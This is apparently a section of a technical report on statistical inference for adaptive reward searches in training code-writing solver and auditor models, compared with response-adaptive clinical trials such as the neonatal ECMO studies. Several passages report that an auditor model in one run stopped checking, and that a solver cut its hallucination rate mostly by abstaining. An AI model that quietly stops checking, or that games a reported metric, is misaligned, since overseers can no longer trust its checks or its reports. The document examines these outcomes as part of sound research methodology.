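Thompson sampling's selection probabilities reveal every difference between the arms' earlier averages, so an interval that is valid given those probabilities cannot use more of the early data. An ε-greedy algorithm, which mostly picks the current leader and otherwise explores at random, reveals only which arm was leading in each batch. Chen and Andrews can therefore use more of the early data, which shortens the average interval to 0.246, compared with 0.310 for the last batch alone. *Early Stopping in Contextual Bandits and Inferences* (2025) uses a similar truncated normal distribution for experiments that stop early.

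These results suggest that a team with 80 rounds could search for 40, name the leading profile, and spend the other 40 choosing at random between that profile and the default. If a single round's score has a noise level of 0.06, the team could use the last 40 rounds to estimate the difference to within about ±0.04. That is narrower than the ±0.05 calculated earlier for a full 80-round search, and it needs no correction for the choice of winner. The team should leave out the total of the earlier scores, because drift would make it misleading. Carry-over would still limit the result to one-round performance.

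In the Princeton log, the winner's lead is about what luck would produce. Eight equally good profiles with independent standard errors of 0.05 would typically spread over a range of 0.14, but the controller's final averages span only 0.017. The independent part of their error must therefore be much smaller than 0.05. (An error that all the profiles share, such as an unusually easy set of test problems, moves every average equally and cannot create a winner.) The eight averages have a standard deviation of 0.0055. If that were all noise, the top profile would exceed the overall mean by about 0.008 on average. The actual winner, lenient solver catch, exceeds it by 0.009.

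### The best of 64 pairs

Agarwal and colleagues tested a grid of 64 solver-auditor pairings. The best score, 0.286, came from pairing the final solver with the auditor saved at round 22. The grid's average of 0.165 is a poor benchmark because it includes barely trained models. A fairer comparison uses the 30 pairings of the last five solvers with the last six auditors, where training had mostly leveled off.

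Those 30 scores average 0.238 and have a standard deviation of 0.025. If all 30 pairs were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, we would expect the highest score to be about $0.238+2.04\times0.025\approx0.288$. The actual highest is 0.286, so the grid results are no evidence that this pair is better than the others.

Another estimate uses the rest of the grid. The final solver averaged 0.242 over all eight auditors, 0.077 above the grid's mean, and the round-22 auditor averaged 0.197 over all eight solvers, 0.032 above the mean. If these advantages are additive, the pair should score $0.165+0.077+0.032=0.274$. This is probably still a little high, since the best cell contributes to both averages and the round-22 auditor has the highest average of the eight. A reasonable forecast for the pair on similar problems is between 0.24 and 0.27.

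Agarwal and colleagues tested each pair on 200 problems with two answers per problem. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of about 0.8, each pair's score has a standard error of roughly 0.05. A simultaneous interval for 64 pairs extends 3.36 standard errors on each side of the best pair's score, from about 0.12 to 0.45, which supports the claim that the best pair does better than returning empty answers. The conditional interval would be useless here because the next two pairs scored 0.278 and 0.277.

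The grid does not show that the round-22 auditor is a better partner for the final solver than the final auditor, whose pairing scored 0.213. After removing each solver's and each auditor's average, the remaining variation between cells has a standard deviation of about 0.028, so the difference of 0.073 is only 1.8 standard errors, even before allowing for having picked the best of 64. The grid supports broader claims better. For example, the rise of 0.19 from the first solver's average to the last's is far more than noise of this size could explain. The researchers could settle the question about the auditors without training anything, since testing the two saved pairs on about 1,200 new problems should be enough to detect a true difference of 0.05.

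## What clinical trials with adaptive allocation have taught

Medical researchers met most of these problems long before anyone used a bandit to train a language model. Thompson proposed his sampling rule in 1933 so that fewer patients would receive the worse treatment. As results came in, a trial would assign more patients to the treatment that was doing better. Statisticians now call this response-adaptive randomization. The trial still assigns each patient at random, but the probabilities depend on how earlier patients fared.

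Adaptive allocation became popular in machine learning but remains rare in medicine. In *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) attribute about twenty years of reluctance to use it largely to the controversy over a life-support machine for newborns.

### One infant on conventional care

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) drains blood from a vein, adds oxygen outside the body and pumps the blood back, so that damaged lungs can rest. By the early 1980s, surgeons at three centers had tried it on 55 dying newborns, and 56% had survived. A group at the University of Michigan wanted a randomized trial, but was reluctant to withhold from half the infants a treatment that might save their lives.

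Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, therefore used a "randomized play-the-winner" rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care.
2. For each infant, the statistician draws a ball at random, notes the treatment and puts the ball back.
3. If the infant survives, the statistician adds a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, the new ball is for the other treatment.
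4. Randomization ends once the urn has gained ten balls of one kind.

The first infant drew ECMO and survived. The second drew conventional care and died. Each outcome added one ECMO ball, so the third infant had a 75% chance of ECMO. That infant and the next seven all drew ECMO and survived, which ended the randomization. Two more infants then received ECMO and survived. In total, all eleven infants on ECMO survived, and the one infant on conventional care died.

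The design carried a substantial chance of such a lopsided split. If ECMO always worked and conventional care never did, this urn would assign at most one of the first ten infants to conventional care 36% of the time, and none 9% of the time. Starting with three balls of each kind would cut those figures to 13% and 2%. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that two or three pairs of balls would have been better.

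A single control patient provides little evidence about conventional care. According to Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, commentators pointed out that the control patient, an infant, was the most severely ill in the study. Another hospital reported that all 15 of its infants with a similar condition had survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

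### Five p-values from twelve infants

Statisticians disagreed about how strong the Michigan evidence was. *ON INFERENCES FROM WEI BIASED COIN DESIGN FOR CLINICAL-TRIALS* (Begg, 1990) compares five p-values for the same twelve infants.

| p-value | Assumed randomization | What the calculation holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Ordinary | Ignores the urn |
| 0.051 | Urn | The order of survivals and deaths |
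| 0.083 | Ordinary | The number of deaths and the number of infants on each treatment |
| 0.28 | Urn | The number of deaths and the number of infants on each treatment |
| 0.62 | Urn | The order of survivals and deaths, and the number of infants on each treatment |

The arithmetic behind two of these shows why they differ so much. Suppose the treatments were equally good, so that the second infant would have died and the others survived on either treatment. The urn would then produce the observed assignments with probability 1/26, and would give ECMO to all twelve infants with probability 1/78. Every survivor received ECMO under both sets of assignments, and the two probabilities add up to 0.051.

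The value of 0.62 comes from also holding fixed that exactly one infant received conventional care. The urn would produce exactly one such infant with probability 0.0624, and would produce exactly one who then died with probability 0.0385, which is 0.62 of the first figure. Holding the eleven-to-one split fixed discards most of the evidence, because the split arose from the infants on ECMO continuing to survive.

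Of the five, 0.051 seems the most reasonable, because it accounts for the design and still uses the split as evidence. Wei, Smythe and colleagues (1990), in *Statistical Inference with Data-Dependent Treatment Allocation Rules*, likewise conclude that analysts should not ignore the design, and that methods that do not hold the split fixed perform much better in small and moderate trials. The 0.051 figure slightly overstates the evidence, since it treats all twelve infants as if the urn had assigned them. The same calculation for the first ten, before randomization ended, gives 0.064.

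The Michigan group had designed the trial to pick a treatment, not to test one. If the two survival rates differed by at least 40 percentage points, the design had at least a 95% chance of picking the better treatment. But if the rates were equal, it would still have picked ECMO half the time, as Ware and a colleague objected. In a comment printed with Ware's paper, the statistician Donald Berry replied that such error rates average over results that never happened. He thought that the trial and the earlier records together were ample evidence for ECMO, and that assigning more infants to conventional care was unethical.

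### The trials that followed

Ware and his colleagues in Boston ran another trial with a different compromise. They randomized infants equally, in blocks of four, until four had died on one of the treatments. All later infants then received the other treatment. This guaranteed a reasonable number of controls and avoided a long period in which a few patients would still be assigned a treatment that looked worse.

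The UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group ran the decisive trial, reported in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996). It used conventional randomization to compare referral to an ECMO center with continued conventional care for 185 infants from 55 hospitals.

| Trial | Allocation | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional care |
|---|---|---|---|
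| Michigan | Urn | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Boston, first phase | Equal | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Boston, second phase | ECMO only | 1 of 20 | None treated |
| UK | Conventional | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

The Boston results show the danger of using old records as a baseline. In 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 comparable infants at the two Boston hospitals died on conventional care, but in the trial only 4 of 10 infants on conventional care died. Selection may explain part of the gap. Ware acknowledges that the researchers had searched the records for subgroups with high mortality, which is another form of the winner's curse.

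The adaptive part of the Boston design also gained less than the researchers had hoped. An ordinary trial with ten infants per group would have had 80% power to detect the difference they were looking for, and the researchers had randomized 19 infants when they stopped. The p-value was then 0.054. Including the next infant, who would also have received ECMO under ordinary randomization, lowers it to 0.043.

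In the UK trial, assignment to ECMO reduced the risk of death by 45%, with a 95% interval from 23% to 61%. The monitoring committee recommended stopping early because the advantage was clear. In *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2001) still found a benefit when the children were four.

So the Michigan trial had picked the right treatment but had not produced evidence that other doctors could rely on. In *Our study 20 years on*, Macrae and Field (2016), two of the British trialists, recall that the poor quality of the two American trials held back the wider use of ECMO for newborns.

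### What simulations show

The ECMO dispute concerned a dozen patients, but simulation can show how an allocation rule behaves over thousands of trials. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients divided between two treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. They counted an imbalance as large if the worse treatment got over 20 more patients than the better one.

| Allocation rule | Average successes | Average extra patients on the better treatment | Chance of a large imbalance toward the worse one |
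|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin for each patient | 60 | 0 | 6.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 95 | 13.7% |
| Damped Thompson sampling | 63 | 50 | 3.8% |
| Fixed target ratio, estimated as the trial runs | 61 | 17 | 0.3% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 70 | 200 | 0% |

The damped rule, by Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen, raises each treatment's Thompson probability to a power $c$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. In this version, $c$ rises from near 0 at the start to 0.5 at the end, so the rule responds weakly to early results, when luck has the most influence. Even at $c=0.5$, a treatment with a 90% chance of being assigned under Thompson sampling has only a 75% chance.

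The target ratio in the fourth row is $\sqrt{p_1}:\sqrt{p_0}$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the two success rates. It minimizes the expected number of failures for a given level of statistical power. Here it sends 54% of patients to the better treatment, so it is safe but gains only one success per 200 patients. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders arises because they have different rows in mind.

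Damped versions of Thompson sampling also lose power in two-arm trials, as the original does. However, equal allocation isn't always the most powerful. The best design for comparing two averages assigns patients to each arm in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes. For success rates of 25% and 35%, that means a split of 48% to 52%, which is hardly an improvement on equal allocation. The evidence is more mixed with several arms. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which adaptive rules beat designs that drop weak arms in stages when only one treatment worked. They also cite simulations with five arms in which common adaptive rules picked the best treatment much less often than equal randomization did.

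The downward bias in an arm's average tends to be small under the play-the-winner rule if the trial runs to its planned end. It can be larger under rules that strongly favor the leading arm. In simulations by Thall and colleagues that allowed early stopping, most of the bias came from comparing the treatments continuously, not from the adaptive randomization.

**Time trends.** The success rate can drift during a trial if healthier patients enroll late. Robertson and colleagues describe simulations with 100 patients and two equally good treatments, in which the success rate rose by up to 24 percentage points during the trial. The false-positive rate stayed just above 5% under the target-ratio rule. It rose from about 9% without a trend to almost 15% under damped Thompson sampling, and from 5% to almost 25% under a bandit rule designed to benefit patients as much as possible.

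### Critics and defenders

Korn and Freidlin (2011) concluded that adaptive randomization has no benefit over equal randomization when a trial compares a new treatment with a control. If a better chance of getting the new treatment would attract more patients, they recommend a fixed two-to-one ratio, which provides that better chance without adaptation. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015), in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, raise scientific and ethical objections, including lower power and bias from drift. By 2020 Thall was advising anyone offered such a design to "Just Say No." Proschan and Evans, writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, called adaptive randomization a noble attempt whose problems outweigh its benefits.

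Robertson and colleagues reply that most of this criticism is based on Thompson sampling and closely related rules, and does not apply to every adaptive rule. They add that analysts can allow for time trends, though they usually lose some power by doing so, and that a trend has to be large to do serious harm. They don't recommend adaptive allocation for trials in general. The reply is a convincing defense of adaptive rules as a class, but it is little reassurance to a designer who is using Thompson sampling, as the Princeton researchers did.

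The ethical case for adaptive randomization is also weaker than it first appears. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, calls it a partial response because some patients still receive the treatment that seems inferior. The ethical case also depends on future patients, whom statisticians include in the "patient horizon", meaning everyone inside or outside the trial whose treatment will depend on the result. In the simulation above, Thompson sampling gained five successes among 200 patients. If it also lowered the chance of identifying the better treatment by five percentage points, each later patient would lose $0.05\times0.10=0.005$ successes on average, and the losses among 1,000 later patients would cancel the gain. Adapting therefore makes most sense for a rare disease, where a large share of all patients are in the trial.

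The argument over response-adaptive randomization continues. *A historical note* (Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, is a response to Korn and Freidlin that had been unpublished since the original exchange. In September, an editorial by Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, accompanied a collection of 19 articles on the method. Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025) note in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* that the method is still less common than other kinds of adaptive design.

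### How modern trials guard against these problems

Two well-known adaptive trials, I-SPY 2 in breast cancer and REMAP-CAP, which began with pneumonia and later added COVID-19, use a form of Thompson sampling to allocate patients, but only as one part of a larger design. I-SPY 2 calculates its probabilities separately for groups of patients with different biomarkers. Robertson and colleagues consider its main feature to be how treatments enter the trial, drop out or "graduate." Graduating makes a treatment a candidate for a later confirmatory trial, so the adaptive stage does not have to provide the final proof.

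**Protecting the control.** *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a practical guide, suggests that trials with several treatments and a common control may do best to give the control a fixed, relatively high share of patients and adapt only the other shares. The control then has patients in every period, which is why such designs work well even when outcomes drift over time. It also has more patients overall, which makes every comparison with it more precise. For $K$ treatments with equally noisy outcomes, the best ratio of control patients to patients on each treatment is $\sqrt K:1$. With 80 rounds, a default and seven alternatives, this ratio would give the default 22 rounds and each alternative about eight, making the standard error of each comparison with the default about 9% smaller than under equal allocation.

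Before a trial starts, trialists simulate the design thousands of times under the assumption that no treatment works, and tighten the analysis if false positives are too common. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discusses this practice in its 2019 guidance on adaptive designs. A reward search can do the same with almost no compute, because simulating the controller requires no training. A designer might simulate eight equally good profiles, with a score that rises by 0.2 over the search and noise of 0.05 per round, and count how often the planned analysis gives a false positive. Further simulations could add a better profile, or carry-over of various strengths. Robertson and colleagues warn that simulations guarantee nothing about conditions that weren't simulated. This limitation matters more for a reward search, because nobody has a reliable model of how reward profiles interact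 during training.

**Fixing the rules in advance.** The FDA's guidance covers principles for designing, running and reporting adaptive trials, and lists what a sponsor should submit so that the agency can evaluate the design, according to *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators agree on common standards, is preparing a guideline called E20 and endorsed a draft, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), for public consultation on June 25, 2025. The draft concerns confirmatory trials and defines an adaptive design as one with prospectively planned changes, according to *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials* (2025), so improvised changes don't fit the definition.

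European comments on the draft ICH E20 guideline closed on November 30, 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies praised the draft overall but objected to having to justify choosing an adaptive design, which they said would take more effort than justifying an ordinary one. Asking for that justification seems fair in a reward search, because using the profiles equally would often have little downside.

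### Which lessons apply to a reward search

The Princeton study closely resembles the Michigan trial. A whole training run corresponds to a patient, and the single run under the default profile may have gone unusually badly, just as the Michigan control infant was unusually ill.

Treating one infant in a trial does not affect the next, so the control patients show what conventional care does on its own. Giving the default a protected share of the rounds would not supply the missing controls, because the effects of earlier rounds carry over into later ones. Protected rounds would help an analyst separate the default's one-round effect from drift, but not estimate its fixed-run value.

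Time trends are also a bigger problem for a reward search than for most trials. The largest trend in the simulations with 100 patients was about half the standard deviation of one patient's outcome. The rise in score across Princeton's saved solvers was about four times the standard error of a single test. The defenders' point that only large trends do harm isn't reassuring here, because training is meant to produce improvement. The choice of profiles also causes part of the trend, whereas the treatments in a trial don't change who enrolls next.

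Adaptive rules need quick results, so trialists sometimes use an early sign of success in place of the outcome they care about, and the two can differ. Bartlett and colleagues counted infants as survivors when they were discharged from the hospital, but three of the eleven ECMO survivors later died, two of them with congenital disorders that the doctors had not diagnosed before treatment. Similarly, the score after one round can look good under a profile whose auditor would stop checking after many more rounds.

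Other precautions transfer with little change. A search should try every profile several times before it starts to adapt, as a later trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine did to avoid ending up with too few controls. The designer should write down one analysis before the first round, because anyone free to choose among the five ECMO p-values afterward could have reported almost any conclusion. Trialists try to hide the current allocation probabilities from the doctors who enroll patients. An engineer who can see which profile is ahead may be quicker to restart a disappointing round, so restarts should follow a fixed rule in the software. If rounds crash more often under some profiles, omitting the crashed rounds can distort the controller's choices, as missing outcomes can in a trial.

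The ethical reason for adapting does not apply to reward search, since a poor round uses up computing time instead of harming a patient. In the Princeton study, each round took about a quarter of a GPU-hour of training. The equivalent of the patient horizon is the number of future models that will use the chosen profile. The more such models a team plans to train, the more a wrong choice matters compared with a few wasted rounds.

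## Confirming the result with fresh training runs

Even a well-corrected interval from a search log describes only one search, so a team has to train new models to find out whether the result would happen again.

### The headline results

In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the solver's hallucination rate (wrong code as a share of all responses) on 200 validation problems fell from 61.9% at the start of the adaptive run to 28.6% at the end. The fixed alternatives ended at 59.8% (default profile), 60.8% (fixed-binary) and 62.2% (solver trained alone), so the adaptive run's final rate was 52% lower than the best of these. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptive run's rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for fixed-binary and 85.25% for the original model.

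Most of this improvement came from abstaining. When the researchers made the final solver answer every validation problem, it failed on 58% of them, about as often as the baselines, and on 86% of the problems it would normally have skipped. These figures imply that it normally abstains on about a third of the problems.

| Solver | Abstains | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive run, answering normally | about 34% | about 37% | 28.6% |
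| Same solver, forced to answer | 0% | 42% | 58% |
| Trained alone, with a small reward for abstaining | 97.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Skipping a third of the problems at random would have cut the error rate from 58% to 38%. The further fall to about 29% reflects skill at recognizing problems the solver would get wrong. (The approximate figures ignore truncated answers.) There is less evidence that it learned to write better code, since 85% of its forced answers on LiveCodeBench failed, the same as for the original model.

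The adaptive solver also had a lower principal value on LiveCodeBench than fixed-binary, the solver trained alone, or the original model. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to its frequent abstentions, but their table shows that this explanation is incomplete. An abstention is worth 0.1, while a wrong answer is worth 0.5 if the auditor catches it and −1.0 if not. Replacing wrong answers with abstentions therefore lowers the value only if the auditor would have caught more than 73% of them. The solver gave up almost no correct answers by abstaining, since it got 99% of the skipped problems wrong when forced to answer them. Unless the catch rates were that high, the lower value must have another cause, such as an auditor that missed more of the remaining errors. Reporting each system's catch rate on LiveCodeBench would show whether abstentions could explain the lower value.

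The solver in the last row of the table has a hallucination rate 98% below the best baseline's, a much larger reduction than the adaptive run achieved, but it almost never answers. The principal value ranks the two solvers sensibly, at about 0.10 for this solver and 0.21 for the one from the adaptive run. A team should therefore name one primary metric before training and always report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.

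### What an interval clustered by problem leaves out

The published intervals are clustered by problem and come from one training run per method, so they show how much a score might change if the same saved models were tested on different problems, but not how much it might change if the researchers trained new models. A new run would use the training problems in a different order and sample different answers, and an adaptive search would also pick different profiles.

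*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn to act in small grid worlds, separates these sources of variation. Adapted to $R$ training runs, $P$ problems and $K$ answers per problem, its formula for the variance of a method's average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{problem}}}{RP}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{RPK}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{problem}}}{P}.$$

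The first term covers real differences between trained models. The second covers some runs doing better than others on particular problems, the third covers luck in sampling answers, and the fourth covers the difficulty of the problems chosen. With one run, clustering by problem captures the last three terms but not the first.

Suppose the hallucination rate has standard deviations of 0.05 between runs, 0.20 for the run-by-problem effect, 0.28 between answers and 0.35 between problems. With eight answers per problem, the standard errors are as follows.

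| Design | Leaving out run variation | Including it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 200 problems | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| 1 run, 2,000 problems | 0.009 | 0.051 |
| 5 runs, 200 problems | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| 5 runs, 2,000 problems | 0.008 | 0.024 |

Testing one training run on ten times as many problems makes the published interval much narrower but barely reduces the actual error. Comparing two methods on the same problems cancels most of the error due to the choice of problems, but not the error due to variation between training runs, because each method has its own runs.

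A result from one training run can therefore look statistically significant and still disappear when the model is retrained. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), fine-tuning a model on 2,348 examples instead of 2,000 seemed to reduce its error rate by 0.010, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.020. The benefit disappeared when the researchers retrained with new random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices).

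One run is enough for some claims. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, accepts a single seed for a measurement that stays nearly constant across settings within one trial, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy from training.

### How much training runs differ

Recent studies of language models report very different values of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, depending on what they measured. Accuracy often varies little between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting, and their LiveCodeBench accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and less than 0.5 at 32 billion. For models trained to act as agents, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found a spread of about 1.6 to 2.0 points between runs, only slightly more than the difference between two evaluations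 of the same model.

Even variation this small can reverse a small gain. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a modified GRPO with the standard version on competition mathematics. With one try per problem, the modified version led by 1.0 point in the main run but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with two other seeds. With 256 tries per problem, it led in all three runs.

Hallucination in the Princeton setup depends on how often the solver abstains, and behavior of this kind can vary more between runs than accuracy does. A gap of 31 points would need no further runs to confirm it if the hallucination rate varied by only two points, but the rate may vary by more than that. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 68.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is less than 1% of the average, while the standard deviation in response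 length was 12% of its average. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across three seeds, although that was in fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

With some training methods, runs can also end in two very different ways. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on games in which cooperation pays. In one game, two runs ended up always defecting while the others learned to earn more. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) measured how often a trained agent made a particular click. An earlier draft based a claim on a single run in which the agent never made the click in 14 attempts. Across five seeds, the rate ranged from 0% to 86%, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

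The default run in the Princeton study, whose auditor stopped checking, may be an outcome of this kind. If so, it matters most how often the collapse happens. One collapse in one run rules out only probabilities below 5%, at 95% confidence. Two more default runs would add a lot, because three collapses in three runs would rule out anything below $0.05^{1/3}\approx37\%$. Five in five would rule out anything below 55%.

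Some informal evidence suggests that the adaptive result was not a fluke. A run with a smaller auditor, of 3 billion parameters, reached a principal value of 0.17, and the 40-round search did better than the main one. These runs changed the design, so they are not replications, but they make one lucky seed a less likely explanation. Agarwal and colleagues also mention additional seed runs during development but do not report all of them. Publishing those scores would require no new training and would show whether the main run was typical. If a team ran three seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05 and reported the best, its score would be too good by about 0.04 on average.

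### How many runs to make

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a method's score from run to run and $\delta$ the smallest difference the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided 5% test, each method needs roughly

$$R\approx15.7\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}+1$$

runs. The added 1 allows for having to estimate $s$ from the same few runs.

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 0.05 | To detect 0.10 | To detect 0.31 (the Princeton gap) |
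|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 64 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 143 | 37 | 5 |

Five runs per method would be enough to confirm an effect as large as the published one, even if results vary widely between runs. They would not reliably distinguish two good methods that differ by 0.05. If some runs collapse, averages and normal approximations become misleading, so the team should also compare how many runs collapsed under each method.

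*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives a small example of the analysis. It compares two methods trained with the same three seeds, and the new method led by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. The mean lead is 3.15 points, with a standard error of $0.61/\sqrt3\approx0.35$. With three pairs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 1.64 to 4.65 points.

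Pairing runs by seed is meant to cancel luck that both methods share, but here treating the six runs as independent gives a narrower interval, from 2.40 to 3.90. Two runs with the same seed may have little in common once different rewards have changed the models. The team should decide before seeing the scores whether to pair the runs, and should not assume that both methods' scores vary equally. In *PRIOR* (2026), the standard deviation after GRPO was 0.19 points from one starting point and 1.08 from another.

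### Control runs

Repeating the search and the default run would show whether the gap is real, but not what causes it. Possible causes include a profile that is better than the default, the variety of profiles, their order, and the controller's use of scores. The controls below separate these possibilities.

| New runs | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The whole search, with new seeds | How well the procedure works on average and how much it varies |
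| Each profile used throughout | Whether one fixed profile does as well as searching |
| The averaged reward list, used throughout | Whether rewards have to change during training |
| A profile picked uniformly at random each round | Whether the controller's use of scores helps |
| A recorded schedule, replayed on new models | Whether the controller has to react to the models it is training |

Random switching is the most informative control for the Princeton study because the controller's picks were close to random. If random switching produces the same hallucination rate as the controller, the result is due to variety, and a team can drop the controller and its evaluations.

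In a replay, fresh models train under the 80 recorded profiles in their original order, regardless of how they perform. If repeated searches do better than replays, reacting to the current models helps. If replays do better than random switching, the recorded order itself is useful. Each new search should supply one schedule to replay, so that the conclusion does not depend on the first search alone.

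Every comparison should be between trained models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies language models that improve even when their rewards are random. It found that two checkpoints given exactly the same answers and random rewards could end up with different results. A rise in score during a search is therefore weak evidence that the search chose its rewards well.

According to the study's compute table, the adaptive run was allocated 20 hours on three H100 GPUs (two for training and one for evaluation), or 60 GPU-hours, though it may have used less. A fixed run took about 22.5 GPU-hours of training.

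| Runs | Number | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches | 5 | 300 |
| Random switching | 5 | 113 |
| Replays | 5 | 113 |
| Averaged list | 5 | 113 |
| Each fixed profile once | 8 | 180 |
| The best fixed profile again, with new seeds | 5 | 113 |

The whole set would take about 930 GPU-hours, plus final evaluations, compared with about 125 for the main runs in the paper. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost less than $3,000. The last row avoids the need for a winner correction. A team with less money could start with three random-switching runs, which would take about 68 GPU-hours. If all three end near the adaptive run's 28.6%, the case for the controller is already weak.

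### Reusing the scoring problems

A search that scores every round on the same problems can adapt to them. If one profile happens to suit those 200 problems, the controller uses it more, and later scores will overstate how well the models do on other problems. The risk grows with the number of rounds and with how strongly the controller responds to scores.

It is unclear how far the Princeton search avoided this. Agarwal and colleagues used separate evaluators to guide the controller and to run the main comparison, but separate evaluators can still use the same problems. The paper lists 3,609 training problems and 200 validation problems, and the main comparison apparently used all 200. According to the description of the algorithm, the controller's scores came from held-out problems, but the table of final estimates labels them "training PV" (principal value). If the scores did come from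 held-out problems, these were probably the same 200.

The controller cannot have adapted much to the 200 problems, since its picks barely depended on the scores. The researchers' decisions are a greater concern. They used the same problems for the baselines and side experiments, so any design choice they made after seeing those results could have favored these problems.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a way to use a held-out set many times. The analyst never sees the held-out score directly. Each time the analyst asks for a score, software compares the score on the training data with the score on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out problems. If they disagree, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times.

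Adding noise to the answers keeps anyone from tailoring later choices to particular problems. When $k$ questions, each depending on earlier answers, reuse the same $n$ problems without noise, the worst-case error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Noise can reduce this to about $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 80 rounds and 200 problems, these are 0.63 and 0.21, so even the better guarantee would be of little use without thousands of problems. Thompson sampling gives similar protection in practice because it adds noise to every average before choosing.

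The team still needs a final test set that neither the controller nor the researchers have used. The team should use it once, after all training has finished and the analysis code is final. If disappointing results lead the team to change the design, it needs a new test set, because the old one has influenced a decision. LiveCodeBench came closest to this role in the Princeton study, provided nobody consulted it during development.

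The final set also has to be large. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each and found that accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics test could vary by up to 15 points from sampling alone. It is also good practice to test every run's final checkpoint and never choose a seed or checkpoint by its test score, as *MLToolBench* (2026) does.

### Estimating the procedure value by simulation

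Repeating a search five times is expensive, so it is tempting to estimate the procedure value from a single log. Bandit Simulation for Inference, the method by Praharaj and colleagues, does this by rerunning the controller in software:

1. Estimate the distribution of scores under each profile from the log, for example its mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. If an adaptive controller produced the log, use estimates weighted by the selection probabilities.
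2. Run the controller from the beginning against these distributions. Whenever it picks a profile, draw a score at random from that profile's distribution.
3. Repeat this many times and average the scores. The experiments in the paper use 20,000 simulated searches.
4. Calculate how much the average would change if each estimated mean were slightly different, and combine this with the uncertainty in the means to get an interval.

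If the scores follow normal distributions with known standard deviations, the sensitivity in step 4 is

$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\mu_a}=\frac1T\,E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}\left(1+\frac{y_t-\mu_a}{\sigma_a^2}\sum_{t'>t}y_{t'}\right)\right],$$

where $\theta$ is the expected average score over $T$ rounds. The 1 in parentheses is the direct effect of a better profile on the rounds that use it. The other term is the indirect effect, because a high score now changes which profiles the controller picks later. The analyst can calculate both from the simulated searches.

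With an adaptive log, the guarantee holds only if the controller gave every profile at least some minimum probability in each round. The guaranteed interval is also wide, because the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.94 for eight unknown means. Praharaj and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with three arms. Its 90% intervals covered the true value reliably, while those from standard methods often fell well short of 90% coverage. The narrower interval, which uses the usual multiplier, also worked well in these tests, although it has no guarantee for adaptive logs.

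The method can also estimate the difference between two algorithms, such as Thompson sampling and random switching, without running the second one. If we apply it to the Princeton estimates, the difference is below 0.01, because even the top profile's average is only 0.009 above the average of all eight.

That estimate depends on the assumption that each profile's scores come from one fixed distribution. This is a strong assumption for a search that keeps training the same models, and the Princeton data contradict it. A simulator fitted to the final averages would predict a score of about 0.27 for a run that used the default profile throughout, but the real run's validation score was negative at all 80 checkpoints. The simulator would also start every search at about 0.27, whereas the real search began below zero and climbed.

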